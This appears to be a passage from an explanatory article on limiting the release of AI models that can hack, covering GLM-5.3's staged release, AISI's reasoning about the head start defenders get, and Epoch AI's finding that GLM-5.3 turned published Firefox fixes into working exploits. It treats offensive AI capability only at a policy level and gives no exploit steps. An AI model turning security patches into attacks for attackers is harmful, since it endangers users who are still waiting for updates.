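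Zhipu AI, an open developer, also delayed wide release of GLM-5.3, first giving it only to selected security partners in controlled environments. By October, Epoch AI was ranking it as the best open-weight model for hacking, so any protection from this restriction was brief.

AISI treats the months before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. With a limited release, companies such as Apple can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. For example, if the most important repairs take four months, defenders finish in time when open models are six months behind, but not when they are two months behind. A close open rival therefore makes a limited release less useful, but it is also a reason to give defenders access quickly.

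The organisations that Anthropic or OpenAI selects benefit first. Others may have to defend themselves with open models, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article thought this was overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics within a week as a criminal group can.

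Open models can already turn some security fixes into attacks. When a software maker publishes the code for a fix before users receive the update, an attacker can study it to find the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, as Astra did, because the fix shows where to look. Restricting Astra's strongest hacking functions therefore still keeps from the public an ability that GLM-5.3 hasn't been shown to have, but it doesn't protect people waiting for a Firefox update.
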